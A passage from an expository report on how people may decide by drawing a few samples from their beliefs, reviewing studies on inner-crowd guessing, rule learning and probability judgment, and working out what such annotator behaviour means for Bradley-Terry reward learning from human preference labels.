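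Four features make 16 possible objects, which leaves seven for a test. The two simple rules agree on three of these and disagree on four. If half the learners in a class follow each rule, the class splits evenly on each disputed object, but each learner's seven answers follow one of only two patterns. If every learner instead picks one of the two rules at random for each object, the class still splits evenly on each disputed object, but the answers to those four objects form 16 equally common patterns. Only one learner in eight then gives answers that fit one of the rules on every object.

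Goodman and colleagues point out that averages can't show whether people match the full posterior on every item or each hold one rule drawn from it. To find out, they reexamined the answer patterns of more than 100 learners in a 1994 experiment by Nosofsky, Palmeri and McKinley. Vul and colleagues recount that the Bayesian model fitted the average answers almost perfectly but fitted the patterns over seven test items poorly, even with an allowance for random errors. Each learner's answers were much more consistent with one another than the model predicted. They looked as if each learner applied one or a few rules, with the number of learners using each rule proportional to its posterior probability.

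Repeated tests of the same people support this reading. Goodman and colleagues cite Lamberts (2000), whose participants classified test objects over many rounds. Each participant's classifications varied far less from round to round than one would expect from the group average.

This is evidence against the idea that learners share one posterior and draw a new sample from it for each answer, at least in rule learning. It is weaker evidence that anyone drew a rule at random. A learner who happened to notice the first feature and stopped looking once it worked well enough would give the same seven answers. So would a Bayesian who firmly expected the first feature to matter from the start. The argument for random draws is that the mix of rules across learners resembles the model's posterior. That resemblance depends on the modellers, who decided which rules a learner could consider and usually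 reported the best fit from eight settings of the tolerance for exceptions.

### Asking the same person again

We can also look for variation within a person by repeating a question. In *Measuring the Crowd Within* (2008), Vul and Pashler asked participants eight general-knowledge questions, such as what percentage of the world's airports are in the United States. They then asked the same questions again without warning, either immediately or three weeks later. The average of a person's two guesses was more accurate than either guess alone, and the gain was larger after three weeks.

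If each person had one best guess and reported it every time, the second guess would repeat the first and averaging the two would not improve accuracy. Vul and Pashler concluded that people instead sample their answers from an internal probability distribution. Vul and colleagues later made the much stronger claim that the errors in one person's guesses are independent. We can test this by comparing a person's second guess with someone else's guess.

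*The Wisdom of the Inner Crowd in Three Large Natural Experiments* (van Dolder and van den Assem, 2018) has the data for this comparison. At the end of 2013, 2014 and 2015, the Dutch chain Holland Casino offered visitors €100,000 for the closest guess of the number of objects in a large transparent champagne glass. The glass and its contents were the same at every casino. Players made almost 1.2 million guesses over the three years, and about 60,000 people each year guessed more than once.

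Averaging a player's first two guesses reduced the error. In 2013 the mean squared error (on a logarithmic scale) was 3.12 for first guesses, 2.73 for second guesses and 2.47 for the average of the two. But averaging many guesses from one player was at best about as good as averaging two from different players. Five guesses from the same player were as good as 1.4 to 1.7 from different players, and ten were as good as 1.6 to 2.0. By extrapolation, an unlimited number would be as good as 1.6 to 2.1.

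To see why, split the error in guess j by person i into three parts:

$$x_{ij} = \mu + u_i + v_{ij}$$

Here μ is the error that everyone shares, u is the person's lasting bias and v is the noise in a single guess. Let τ² be the variance of u across people, and σ² the variance of v. The average of n guesses by one person has an expected squared error of μ² + τ² + σ²/n, because repetition reduces only the noise. The average of one guess from each of n people has μ² + (τ² + σ²)/n, because a second person brings a new bias as well as new noise. When we let one person guess for ever and ask how many people would do equally well, the answer is

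$$n^* = 1 + \frac{\sigma^2}{\tau^2}$$

After van Dolder and van den Assem removed the effect of learning by averaging each player's guesses in random order, n* was about 1.5. The variance of the players' lasting biases was therefore about twice the variance of the noise, so about two-thirds of the variation between guesses was what this report calls persistent disagreement when it discusses annotators. If every player had drawn each guess independently from one shared posterior, nobody would have had a lasting bias, τ² would have been zero and n* infinite. A person's second guess would then have improved the average as much as a stranger's guess.

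The result is striking because the players all looked at the same glass and no one had inside information. Van Dolder and van den Assem attribute the lasting biases to differences in how players understood the task, in eyesight and in skill with geometry. They expect larger biases in most other settings, where people also have different information.

Some of the bias fades with time. The correlation between a player's first two guesses was above 0.8 when they entered both at once, and about 0.5 when several weeks had passed. In a model that lets part of the similarity decay, that part halved about every eight days. This is roughly what we would expect if people gradually replace a particular estimate or way of counting, or if they gradually forget their last answer. Players chose when to guess again, so the delay itself may not be the cause. A preregistered repeat of Vul and Pashler's experiment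 also didn't find a benefit from waiting. Even with unlimited delay, n* would only reach between 1.75 and 1.99, and the lasting biases would still vary at least as much as the noise.

Some features of the competition could distort the ratio. Players with several entries have a reason to spread them out, which would increase the variation within each person and make the real biases look relatively smaller. Players could also discuss their guesses, which would make different players' guesses more alike. Both would lead van Dolder and van den Assem to underestimate the share of persistent disagreement, so correcting for them would not make the data fit independent draws from a shared posterior any better. Learning across guesses has the same effect, which is why n* was higher before van Dolder and van den Assem put each player's guesses in random order.

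We can translate the ratio into the kind of choice an annotator makes. Suppose we had asked the players whether the glass held more or fewer objects than the median player's estimate. Two players would disagree 50% of the time. If lasting biases account for two-thirds of the variance, and both the biases and the remaining variation are normally distributed, one player asked twice would give different answers about 27% of the time. That figure would be 50% if each answer were an independent draw from a shared posterior, and zero if each player had a fixed opinion.

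Averaging more people would not have removed the shared error μ. The crowd's geometric mean was 19% too low in 2013, 32% too low in 2014 and 86% too high in 2015.

### Sorting people into types

In the experiments so far, researchers had to guess at each person's prior. An experiment with bingo cages avoids this problem. El-Gamal and Grether ran it with students at four Californian universities and colleges in the 1990s, and Mu, Rawat and colleagues (2025), in *Who is More Bayesian*, reanalysed the choices of 221 of them. (They gave the same kind of task to versions of ChatGPT, hence the title.)

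Two-thirds of the balls in cage A and half of those in cage B carry a certain letter. The experimenter picks a cage at random, and the students know whether the probability of A is one-third, one-half or two-thirds. The students see six balls drawn from that cage, each returned before the next draw, and then say which cage it was. Suppose the chances were even and four of the six balls carry the letter. This result is 1.40 times as likely from A as from B, so the posterior for A is 58%. If all six carry the letter, it is 85%. In both cases every Bayesian who wants to be right will say A, because they all have the same prior and evidence.

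The students' expected rate of correct answers was 92% to 94% of what a perfect Bayesian would achieve, and paying them for correct answers made little difference. Mu and colleagues then tested whether the students were "noisy Bayesians", who have the correct posterior but choose with a random disturbance. The standard assumption in reward learning is similar, with the reward in place of the posterior. Mu and colleagues rejected the noisy-Bayesian model in favour of one that lets people weigh the prior and the sample differently (the p-value was about 10⁻¹¹). On average, the students gave too much weight to the sample relative to the prior. However, when the model had a bell-shaped disturbance to the belief instead of a disturbance to the choice, Mu and colleagues could not reject correct weights, though that version fitted the choices less well.

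We can also use their fitted values to check the simplest sampling account. For a student facing even chances and four matching balls, the model implies a 74% chance of saying A, compared with 58% under probability matching. Someone would need to take a majority vote among about 15 posterior samples to say A that often. With six matching balls, the model implies 93%, but a person with 15 samples would say A 99.9% of the time, and a person with three would say it 94% of the time. So no fixed number of samples reproduces both figures. A mixture of people comes closer. If some students always give the Bayesian answer and the others use one sample, the first figure requires 38% Bayesians and the second 52%.

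Mu and colleagues found a mixture of types among the students, as a model with three types fitted better than a model with one or two. Across the human experiments they studied, the most efficient type came close to a perfect Bayesian, while a significant share of people gave too much weight either to the sample or to the prior. It is hard to say how common each type is, partly because nobody in the Californian data made more than 20 choices. The proportions also depended on whether Mu and colleagues assigned each student to their most likely type or gave each a probability of belonging to every type.

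Choices also reveal less about beliefs than about behaviour. Mu and colleagues give the example of two people, one of whom has beliefs that respond to evidence 100 times as strongly as the other's on the log-odds scale. The less responsive person's beliefs hardly move from 50%, but that person also has 100 times less noise, so their choice curves are almost identical. This is nearly the same ambiguity as the one between β and the scale of the reward, so a type is better defined by how people choose than by what they believe.

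No single account of the individual fits all of these tasks. The account that treats people as Bayesians who differ only by random slips fails in rule learning and with the bingo cages. The account that treats answers as independent draws from one shared posterior works well for everyday quantities, where few people could have relied on the same two memories throughout, but it fails in rule learning and at the casino. An account of the casino guesses has to allow for people who differ from one another for weeks and also vary from one answer to the next. We don't yet know whether the lasting differences come from a sample that each person keeps or from real differences in knowledge and assumptions. To find out, an experimenter would have to give people new evidence about a question they had already answered and record who changes their mind.

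## How people could decide from a few samples

A well-calibrated annotator who is 70% sure that Ramaphosa is president will be right 70% of the time by always choosing that answer. Drawing one posterior sample and answering with it would be right only 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). Yet the students who predicted baking times and film grosses seem to have answered in roughly this way. Vul and colleagues argue that this needn't be a mistake, because it can yield the most reward for someone with many decisions to make and limited time.

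### From samples to a choice

In their model, a person draws k possibilities from the posterior and works out how good each option would be if each possibility were true. The person then adds up these values for each option and picks the option with the larger total. With U(A, S) for the utility of option A if possibility S is true,

$$\text{choice} = \arg\max_A \sum_{i=1}^{k} U(A, S_i), \qquad S_i \sim P(S \mid \text{evidence})$$

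Suppose the three samples are Ramaphosa, Ramaphosa and Zuma. If a right answer is worth 1 and a wrong one 0, the Ramaphosa answer scores a total of 2 and the Zuma answer 1. As the number of samples, k, grows, the totals become proportional to the true expected utilities, and the person comes to choose as an ideal Bayesian would.

When answers are simply right or wrong, the rule amounts to a majority vote among the samples. If the likelier option has posterior probability p and k is odd, the chance of choosing that option is

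$$q = \sum_{j=(k+1)/2}^{k} \binom{k}{j}\, p^j (1-p)^{k-j}$$

For p = 0.7 this gives 70% with one sample, 78% with three, 84% with five and 87% with seven. A second sample doesn't help if a coin flip breaks ties, because the chance with two samples is p² + p(1 − p), which equals p.

Fixing k in advance is inefficient, because a person who planned to draw five samples has no reason to continue after the first three agree. A better rule is to keep sampling until one option leads by T samples. The statistician Abraham Wald worked out the theory of such rules in the 1940s. The chance of choosing the likelier option is now

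$$q = \frac{p^T}{p^T + (1-p)^T}$$

To see why, take any run of samples that ends with A ahead by T, and swap every A in it for a B and every B for an A. The new run ends with B ahead by T. The original contains T more A's than B's, so it is more probable than its mirror image by a factor of (p/(1 − p))^T. Every run has such a partner, so the overall odds of choosing A are also (p/(1 − p))^T. (This power of the odds is what connects the rule to Boltzmann rationality.)

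A person who samples until one option leads by T takes T(2q − 1)/(2p − 1) samples on average, where p is the chance that each sample favors the likelier option and q is the chance that the person picks that option. At p = 0.7, waiting for a lead of two takes 3.4 samples on average and picks the likelier option 84.5% of the time, slightly more often than deciding after a fixed five samples.

The mirror images also have the same length as the originals, so on any one question, wrong choices should take exactly as long as right ones. Zhu, Sundh and colleagues (2023), in *The Autocorrelated Bayesian Sampler*, point out that people's response times don't follow this pattern. They criticize the version of the rule that psychologists apply to noisy sensory evidence, but the mathematics is the same. The rule is therefore a better model of which option people choose than of how long they take to choose.

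### What the first sample buys

If the likelier option is right with probability p, a person who picks it with probability q is right with probability qp + (1 − q)(1 − p). How much extra samples help depends on p. If p is close to 0.5, even perfect reasoning is hardly better than a coin flip. If p is close to 1, the first sample almost always favours the right answer. The accuracy of a person who uses one sample is (1 − p)(2p − 1) lower than a full Bayesian's, and this gap peaks at 12.5 percentage points when p = 0.75.

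Vul and colleagues average over questions of every difficulty, with p uniform between 0.5 and 1. Guessing is then right 50% of the time and full inference 75%, the average value of p. For one sample the average is

$$2\int_{0.5}^{1} \left[p^2 + (1-p)^2\right] dp = \frac{2}{3}$$

A single sample raises accuracy from 50% to 67%, two-thirds of the possible gain. For any odd number of samples k, accuracy falls short of the 75% maximum by 1/(4(k + 2)), so it is 70% with three samples and 71.4% with five.

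These numbers seem surprisingly good because statisticians usually want many more samples. Bernoulli calculated that he would need over 25,000 observations to be "morally certain" of the probability of a two-way event. But he wanted to estimate the probability itself. Someone choosing between two options only needs to know whether the probability is above or below 50%, and a wrong choice makes little difference when the probability is near 50%.

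### The price of a second sample

If sampling took no time, a person should draw as many samples as possible. Vul and colleagues assume that each sample takes time the person could spend making more decisions. Suppose that each decision takes five seconds plus one second per sample, and a right answer pays a dollar. The table gives the expected earnings per hour.

| Samples per decision | Accuracy | Decisions per hour | Earnings if errors cost nothing | Earnings if an error costs $1 |
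|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (guessing) | 50% | 720 | $360 | $0 |
| 1 | 66.7% | 600 | $400 | $200 |
| 3 | 70% | 450 | $315 | $180 |
| 5 | 71.4% | 360 | $257 | $154 |

Drawing one sample is best under both payment schemes. A person who draws three samples is right more often per decision but makes a quarter fewer decisions.

The best number of samples depends on the ratio of acting time to sampling time, which is 5 here. Vul and colleagues find that with symmetric payoffs, where an error loses as much as a right answer gains, one sample is best for ratios below about 10. The accuracy formula gives an exact boundary of 9. Five samples become better than three at a ratio of 25, and seven become better than five at 49. In general, the best number is the largest odd number whose square is below the ratio, so the ratio must grow a hundredfold to justify ten times as many samples.

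If errors cost nothing, people have even less reason to draw samples. One sample beats guessing only when the ratio exceeds 3, and three samples beat one only when it exceeds 39. The analysis changes if an error costs more than a right answer pays. If it costs twice as much, even an ideal reasoner loses money on average whenever p is below two-thirds, and would do better not to answer.

Vul and colleagues reach similar conclusions for choices among up to 32 options and for estimates, where answers earn more the closer they are to the truth. For estimates, extra samples help most at intermediate difficulty. They compare this to throwing a ball of paper into a bin. Aiming carefully makes sense if the bin is across the room, but not if it is directly under your hand or at the foot of the Empire State Building.

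They suggest that ratios near 10 are reasonable for laboratory tasks, since most trials last a few seconds and considering a hypothesis might take a few hundred milliseconds. They admit that this is speculation.

Indirect evidence comes from 25 published experiments in which people repeatedly predicted which of two outcomes would come next. For each experiment, the researchers calculated how much a participant would gain per choice by always picking the likelier outcome instead of matching its probability. For a 70% outcome and a ten-cent prize, the gain is 12% of the prize, or 1.2 cents. The researchers also estimated the number of samples from how often participants chose the likelier outcome. The logarithms of the gain and the number of samples had a correlation of 0.61 (95% confidence interval 0.28 to 0.81), so people seem to think harder when there is more to gain.

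This is weaker support than it looks, because Bayesians with random errors might also make fewer errors when the stakes are higher. Each experiment also contributes only a group average, which would rise if more participants always chose the likelier outcome, even if nobody drew more samples. And the cost model doesn't strictly predict an effect of stakes. If we multiply every payoff in the table by ten, all the earnings grow tenfold and one sample is still best. Higher stakes justify more samples only if time or effort also has some fixed value outside the task, such as getting home earlier. That is a plausible but additional assumption, and paying participants for correct answers made little difference in the bingo-cage experiment.

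### Hard questions and rare disasters

The uniform spread of difficulty favours small samples because it includes many questions on which extra samples are nearly useless. If every question were instead like the one about the president, with p = 0.7, and payoffs were symmetric, three samples would beat one once the ratio exceeded 3.8. At a ratio of 9, the best number would be five. Vul and colleagues acknowledge that values of p around 0.7 call for more samples, but expect the best number to be much higher only under very constrained conditions. Five is still a small number, so I think this change weakens the argument for "one" much more than the argument for "few".

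Deciding from a few samples works badly when the possible outcomes of a decision have very unequal stakes. Lieder, Griffiths and Hsu, in *Over-representation of extreme events in decision-making reflects rational use of cognitive resources*, give the example of Russian roulette with a six-shot revolver. In five cases out of six the player gets a small thrill, and in the sixth the player dies. A person who decides by sampling one outcome from the correct probabilities will play 83% of the time. They would need 51 samples to refuse at least 99.99% of the time. If the chance of disaster were one in a million, they would need almost 700,000 samples to have even a 50% chance of considering it.

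Lieder and colleagues propose that people instead sample extreme outcomes more often than their probability warrants, and then partly correct for this by giving those samples less weight. They show that the estimate of expected utility varies least when people draw each outcome o with probability

$$\text{proportional to } P(o) \cdot |\Delta u(o) - E[\Delta u]|$$

where Δu(o) is the gain or loss from taking the option if o happens, and E[Δu] is its average.

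An annotator might compare two answers about a drug dose. The first is clearer, which makes it worth 1 more than the second, but it has a 5% chance of containing a dangerous error that would make it worth 100 less. Its average relative value is −4.05, so the annotator should reject it. With two ordinary posterior samples, the annotator would miss the error about 90% of the time and choose the clearer answer. Under the formula of Lieder and colleagues, each draw has a 50% chance of including the error, so two draws miss it only 25% of the time. When one draw includes the error and the other doesn't, correcting for the oversampling gives exactly −4.05.

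This would improve decisions made from few samples, but the annotator's choices would no longer match the posterior. If annotators split 75/25 against the dangerous answer, that would not mean they gave the error a 75% probability. Lieder and colleagues report that people do remember extreme events more often than equally frequent moderate ones, and overestimate how common the extreme ones are.

### Samples that resemble one another

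Vul and colleagues define a sample as an exact, independent draw from the correct posterior. They note that producing even one may take much calculation, which is hard to reconcile with their estimate of a few hundred milliseconds. Most sampling algorithms in statistics start from a guess and change it step by step. Their early output depends on the starting point, and each later value resembles the one before.

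For example, an annotator might start with Zuma because an old headline comes to mind. At each step there is a 50% chance that they reconsider and draw from the correct posterior, which gives Zuma 30%. The chance that they hold Zuma is still 65% after one step and 39% after three. If such annotators stop early to save time, a pool of them will choose Zuma more than 30% of the time. According to Vul and colleagues, an analysis by Lieder, Griffiths and Goodman found that stopping early can still be the best policy when each step takes a lot of time or effort.

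Drawing more samples also helps less when the samples are similar. Suppose the annotator's first sample is a correct draw from the posterior, but each later sample again has only a 50% chance of being a new draw and otherwise repeats the previous one. A majority of three samples then favours Ramaphosa 72% of the time, compared with 78% for three independent samples and 70% for one.

Zhu and colleagues build their model around samples of this kind. They assume that the brain cannot access the posterior directly and can only move between hypotheses. In their example, a person briefly sees 24 dots and has to say whether there were more than 25. The person considers one number after another, each related to the last, and counts how many fall on either side of 25. In this model, most of the variation in people's answers comes from how they generate hypotheses, not from blurred vision.

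There is some direct evidence that people generate ideas in this way. The University of Warwick's *SAMPLING*, the web page of the research project behind this model, describes an experiment in which people learned an arrangement of syllables and then tried to produce them in random order. They tended to move to neighbouring syllables, and a model of local sampling explained the sequences better than one in which people followed learned patterns. Reciting syllables is very different from judging chatbot answers, though. The project also found that people's estimates depend on many of their previous answers, not only the last one, which is more relevant here. If an annotator's samples carry over between items, the annotator will be somewhere between a fresh sampler and a held-hypothesis annotator.

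People may also reuse samples deliberately, to save effort. When Vul and colleagues asked people to guess the price of a diamond ring or a snowboard several times, each person's guesses varied much less than guesses from different people. They accept that this could reflect either reused samples or lasting differences in belief, but favour reuse. One reason is that people with a smaller working memory give less similar answers when asked twice, as we would expect if the similarity came from remembering earlier samples.

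Saving time is a weaker reason to draw few samples when people can reuse them. If someone applies the same samples to ten decisions, the sampling time per decision falls to a tenth. A ratio of action time to sample time of 5 then becomes 50, and with symmetric payoffs the best number of samples rises from one to seven. The time argument therefore supports drawing one new sample per item much better than it supports drawing one hypothesis and relying on it all day. Vul and colleagues also expect people to draw more samples when several choices depend on them. This makes it harder to explain by time savings why people in the rule-learning experiments seemed to apply only one or a few rules to every item, unless finding a plausible rule takes much longer than drawing an ordinary sample.

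### Correcting for a small sample

A person with one sample knows too little to be certain. In *The Bayesian Sampler*, Zhu and colleagues suggest that people allow for this by combining their samples with a generic prior when they state a probability. A simple prior adds one imaginary sample for each answer. Someone whose only real sample favours Ramaphosa would then report 2/3 (67%) instead of 100%. This is sensible because one sample is right two-thirds of the time when difficulty is uniform.

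The correction makes individual estimates more accurate but less consistent with each other. If someone judged the chances of four presidential candidates separately, using a single sample for each, every candidate would get at least 33%, so the four probabilities would add up to at least 133%. Zhu and colleagues use the same mechanism to explain several well-known errors in probability judgment, including the tendency to judge a combination of events more likely than one of the events alone.

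Adding the same number of imaginary samples to both sides can't change which side is ahead, so the annotator's clicks would stay the same and only their confidence ratings would move towards the middle. The later model of correlated samples lets the prior favour one side. In one of its examples, three of five samples favour one answer, and the prior adds two imaginary samples for that answer and one for the other, which gives 5/8, or 62.5%.

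*How many instances come to mind when making probability estimates?* develops a method for inferring how many samples a person uses from how much their estimates vary. Without a prior, an estimate based on N independent samples has a variance of p(1 − p)/N. If someone's repeated estimates of a 70% probability have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, N is about five. A prior reduces the variation, so the calculation has to allow for it. A related analysis at the University of Warwick found that people's estimates fit a small number of samples adjusted by a prior.

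People probably differ in how many samples they draw. In another of the Warwick experiments, poker novices, occasional players and experts judged the probabilities of poker hands. People whose answers were more consistent with one another also tended to be more accurate, as we would expect if some people drew more samples than others.

### Is a person with two samples Bayesian?

Mozer and colleagues would not call someone who decides from a few samples Bayesian. Ordinary statistical practice gives them some support, since two samples are too few to give a picture of a distribution. Vul and colleagues cite a standard textbook on Bayesian data analysis for the guideline that 100 samples are often enough for a reasonable picture of the posterior, but 2,500 or more may be needed to avoid missing rare events.

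Vul and colleagues reply that exact Bayesian inference is impossible for most real problems, and that computer scientists who attempt it also use sampling. Even six variables allow over three million possible causal structures. In their view, a person who takes two samples is doing the same kind of calculation as a statistician who takes 2,500, but stops early for good reasons. The two sides are partly applying different tests, since a person with one or two samples estimates the posterior very poorly but chooses nearly as well as an ideal reasoner, provided the stakes are even.

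Jones and Love (2011), in *Pinning down the theoretical commitments of Bayesian cognitive models*, argue more generally that researchers should separate advances in the mathematics of probability from claims about the mind, and they criticise "Bayesian Fundamentalism" for neglecting psychological mechanisms. Their criticism applies fairly strongly to sampling. If full inference, one sample, correlated samples and samples that overrepresent disasters all count as approximately Bayesian, we learn little about what a person does from that label. The argument that people take few samples because sampling takes time can make this worse. For every odd number of samples, some ratio of acting time to sampling time makes that number optimal. Almost any behaviour can therefore count as rational unless an experimenter measures the ratio, or changes it and predicts how people will respond.

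But the label can still exclude some mechanisms. An approximation to Bayesian inference should improve as a person puts more work into it. Majority voting among posterior samples does improve, since more samples bring the choices closer to those of a full Bayesian. Reporting the smallest remembered case fails this test, as the example of people who each remembered ten cakes showed. A sampler's choice rates should also follow the posterior when new evidence arrives. I think these two predictions are more useful than the label, and people who disagree about the label can test both.

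### Would a few samples pay an annotator?

The time trade-off is different in paid annotation, where acting includes everything an annotator does for an item apart from sampling, such as reading the prompt and both responses. If acting takes a minute and a sample takes 0.3 seconds, the ratio of acting time to sampling time is 200. The best number of samples is then 13 with symmetric payoffs, and seven even if errors carry no penalty, because a few more seconds of thinking add little to the minute already spent.

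However, some samples are much slower. Imagining one way a piece of code might fail and checking whether it does could take 30 seconds. If reading the code took a minute, the ratio of reading time to sampling time would be only 2. One sample would then be best with symmetric payoffs, and guessing without sampling would be best if errors had no penalty.

The model also assumes that every correct answer earns money, which is a poor match for how annotators are paid. An annotator who receives a flat fee per label, with no check on quality, would earn the most by clicking at random without reading anything. One who is paid by the hour gains nothing by hurrying, so only effort and boredom discourage further thought. If an employer checks labels against other annotators' choices, accuracy is rewarded again, but it now means giving the usual answer. When 70% of other annotators choose A, someone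 who always chooses A will agree with a random colleague 70% of the time, while someone who chooses A 70% of the time will agree only 58% of the time. Such checks would push annotators to predict the majority's choice, whatever they think of the responses.

If annotators trade accuracy against time, the best number of samples can therefore vary between items. With symmetric payoffs, an annotator should draw seven samples for a short factual question that takes 15 seconds to read and 0.3 seconds to sample each time, but only one for the code comparison. The annotator's choices would then be least reliable on the items that are slowest to check.

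## Where sample-based choice matches Boltzmann rationality and where it does not

When an annotator samples until one answer leads by T, the chance q of picking the likelier answer follows a logistic curve. With p again as the chance that a single sample favours that answer, dividing top and bottom by p^T gives

$$q = \frac{p^T}{p^T + (1-p)^T} = \frac{1}{1 + \left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^T} = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\left(-T \ln\frac{p}{1-p}\right)}$$

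This is the Bradley-Terry formula with T in place of β and the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), in place of the reward gap, so for this kind of annotator, β measures how long they deliberate before clicking. For an annotator who is 70% sure of Ramaphosa, the log-odds are 0.85. With T = 1, the annotator chooses Ramaphosa 70% of the time, which is probability matching. With T = 3, the rate is 92.7%.

Vul and colleagues used the match in reverse to estimate how many samples people had drawn in the 25 prediction experiments, dividing the log-odds of people's choices by the log-odds of the outcome. For example, if participants choose an outcome with a 70% chance 80% of the time, the result is 1.39/0.85, or 1.64. A lead must be a whole number of samples, so a fractional result suggests a mixture of people, or of trials, with different thresholds.

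The match is exact only for this stopping rule. Someone who always takes a majority vote among three samples behaves as if β were 1.50 when p is 55%, 1.61 when p is 90% and 1.77 when p is 99%. A single fitted β would be slightly wrong for this person, but the error is small compared with the ones below.

### When the log-odds can stand in for the reward

Reward learning is supposed to recover how much better A is than B. A sampler's choices depend on how probable it is that A is better at all. To read the first from the second, we need the log-odds to be proportional to the reward gap,

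$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = c\,(r_A - r_B)$$

with the same c for every comparison. The learner then sees an ordinary Boltzmann-rational annotator with β = cT.

This can happen when an annotator is unsure how much better A is and their uncertainty follows a logistic distribution centred on the true gap, with spread s. Each sample is one guess at the gap, and it favours A with probability σ(gap/s). The condition holds with c = 1/s, provided s is the same for every comparison. If the gap is 0.85 and s is 1, a one-sample annotator chooses A 70% of the time. If s rises to 2 because the responses are long and technical, the rate falls to 60%, and a reward model that assumes a constant β will learn half the true gap.

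The question about the president doesn't satisfy the condition. Suppose a right answer is worth 1 and a wrong one 0. An annotator who thinks one answer has probability p of being right then expects it to be worth p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1, more than the other. Going from 70% to 99% sure makes this gap about 2.5 times as large, but it makes the log-odds about 5.4 times as large. The log-odds therefore exaggerate the value of certainty, though they don't change which answer comes out ahead. Two other kinds of comparison cause more serious problems.

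### One typo

Suppose two draft emails, A and B, are identical except that B misspells "receive" as "recieve". Email A is slightly better, say by 0.05 on a scale where naming the right president is worth 0.85. With β = 1, Boltzmann rationality predicts that annotators will choose A 51% of the time.

A sampler will nearly always choose A. There is no plausible possibility in which the typo improves the email, so every sample favours A, and the annotator picks B only by a slip of the hand. If that happens 1% of the time, a reward model with β = 1 will learn a gap of 4.6. The typo would then count for more than five times as much as naming the wrong president. (Annotators also have to notice the typo. If a fifth of them miss it and guess, A's share is about 90% and the learned gap is 2.2, which is still far too large.)

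Economists have known about this problem since the 1950s. *Moderate Utility* (He and Natenzon, 2023) retells a version that others credit to the statistician L. J. Savage. A child can't decide between a bicycle and a pony. The child is then offered a second bicycle, identical except for minor improvements such as a bell, and still can't decide between a bicycle and the pony. But when made to choose between the two bicycles, the child immediately takes the better one. Bradley-Terry can't describe these choices because it treats an even split between the plain bicycle and the pony as meaning that they have equal rewards. If the bicycle with the bell beats the plain one 99% of the time, it must then also beat the pony 99% of the time.

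People's real choices look like the child's. In an experiment by Tversky and Russo, described by He and Natenzon, prison inmates in Michigan were asked to pick the larger of two rectangles. One rectangle was slightly larger than two others, which had equal areas and were chosen equally often when paired with each other. The inmates picked the larger rectangle 85% of the time against the one with a similar shape, but only 67% of the time against the one with a different shape. In another experiment, 21 students choosing between simple lotteries were about equally likely to pick a safe one or a risky one. They chose a third lottery, which was better than the safe one in every respect, 95% of the time over the safe one but only 78% of the time over the risky one.

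A formula that fits such data divides the difference in value by a measure of how different the options are. In the version that Shubatt and Yang (2024), in *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity*, use for options with several qualities, the choice rate depends on

$$\frac{|\text{total difference in value}|}{\text{sum of the absolute differences in value, quality by quality}}$$

For the two emails, this ratio is 0.05/0.05 = 1, its maximum. If A were instead 1 better on accuracy and 0.95 worse on clarity, the total difference would still be 0.05, but the ratio would be 0.05/1.95, or about 0.03, and the formula would predict a near coin flip. The size of the difference doesn't matter if the better option is at least as good in every respect.

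Shubatt and Yang tested the ratio on large sets of choices between lotteries, between payments at different dates, and between goods with several features. When people faced the same problem twice, they were 15 percentage points more likely to change their choice if the problem had the hardest tradeoffs than if it had the easiest. They also took longer and felt less sure. Closeness in value and differences between people couldn't fully explain these results. For lotteries and dated payments, the new formula for noise improved the predictions of leading models by 10% to 22%.

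Earlier experiments suggest the same. In *Testing Different Stochastic Specifications of Risky Choice*, Loomes and Sugden (1998) gave people each decision problem twice. A model that adds the same kind of random error to every comparison of values predicted that people would choose plainly worse options more often than they did. A model in which people draw their preferences at random for each choice predicted that they would never make such mistakes, but they made a few. The second model is closer to sampling, so it seems reasonable to describe these people as samplers who occasionally make mistakes. In *Testing the 'standard' model of stochastic choice under risk*, Butler, Isoni and Loomes (2012) also found that people systematically violate the assumption that noise is unrelated to other features of the decision.

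None of these experiments involved chatbot responses, but the same pattern is likely to affect preference labels, because annotators often compare responses that differ in many ways at once and sometimes compare near-copies.

### A probable small gain and a rare large harm

In the typo case, a sampler picks the better response, and the learner misjudges only how much better it is. In other cases, the learner can also be wrong about which response is better.

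Suppose a user asks for a script to tidy a folder. With probability 0.9, script A is better than script B by 1 because it is shorter and clearer. With probability 0.1, script A is worse by 20 because it deletes files the user needed. The expected difference is 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 20 = −1.1, so B is the better choice.

An annotator who draws one sample per comparison imagines A working properly in 90% of comparisons, and chooses A in those. From these choices, a reward model with β = 1 learns a reward gap of ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.2 in favour of A. A Boltzmann-rational annotator with β = 1 who knew the expected values would have chosen A only 25% of the time.

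More samples help if the annotator adds up what is at stake in each one. With up to 20 samples, a single imagined disaster outweighs all the imagined successes, so the annotator chooses A only if no disaster comes to mind, which has probability 0.9^k for k samples.

| Samples | Chance of choosing A | Gap learned for A (true gap −1.1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 2.2 |
| 3 | 73% | 1.0 |
| 5 | 59% | 0.4 |
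| 6 | 53% | 0.1 |
| 7 | 48% | −0.1 |
| 13 | 25% | −1.1 |
| 20 | 12% | −2.0 |

The annotator comes to favour B only from seven samples on, when the chance of imagining at least one disaster is 1 − 0.9^7 = 52%. At 13 samples the learned gap happens to be about right, and at 20 it is too large. (The improvement isn't steady. With 22 samples, one disaster no longer outweighs 21 successes, and the chance of choosing A jumps back up to 34%.)

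If the annotator only counts which script wins in each sample, which is the rule that gave us β = T, thinking longer makes the choice worse. The log-odds and the reward gap have opposite signs here, so a higher β makes the annotator choose the worse script more often. With p = 0.9, an annotator who waits for a lead of two chooses A 98.8% of the time, and the learned gap doubles to 4.4.

Lieder and colleagues propose that people bring extreme outcomes to mind more often than their probability warrants. Annotators who do this would do better. Under the proposed formula, the disaster has a 50% chance of appearing in each draw, so an annotator would choose A half the time after one draw and 25% of the time after two. The 25% rate gives a learned gap of −1.1, by coincidence. Reward learning's performance on rare harms therefore depends on which possibilities annotators think of, as well as how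 many. If annotators instead sample outcomes according to their actual probability, collecting more one-sample labels from other people doesn't help, because each person is also 90% likely to choose A.

### Other routes to the same formula

Sampling is one of several ways to derive the Boltzmann formula, and the others give β different meanings.

In the random-utility account that Dong and colleagues use, β is 1/τ, where τ is the scale of the Gumbel disturbance in each evaluation, so a high β means a steady judge. The account's weak point is the assumption that the disturbance is Gumbel. Matějka and McKay write in *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices* that this assumption has no clear economic or psychological justification. A normal distribution gives Thurstone's model instead, which has a similar curve.

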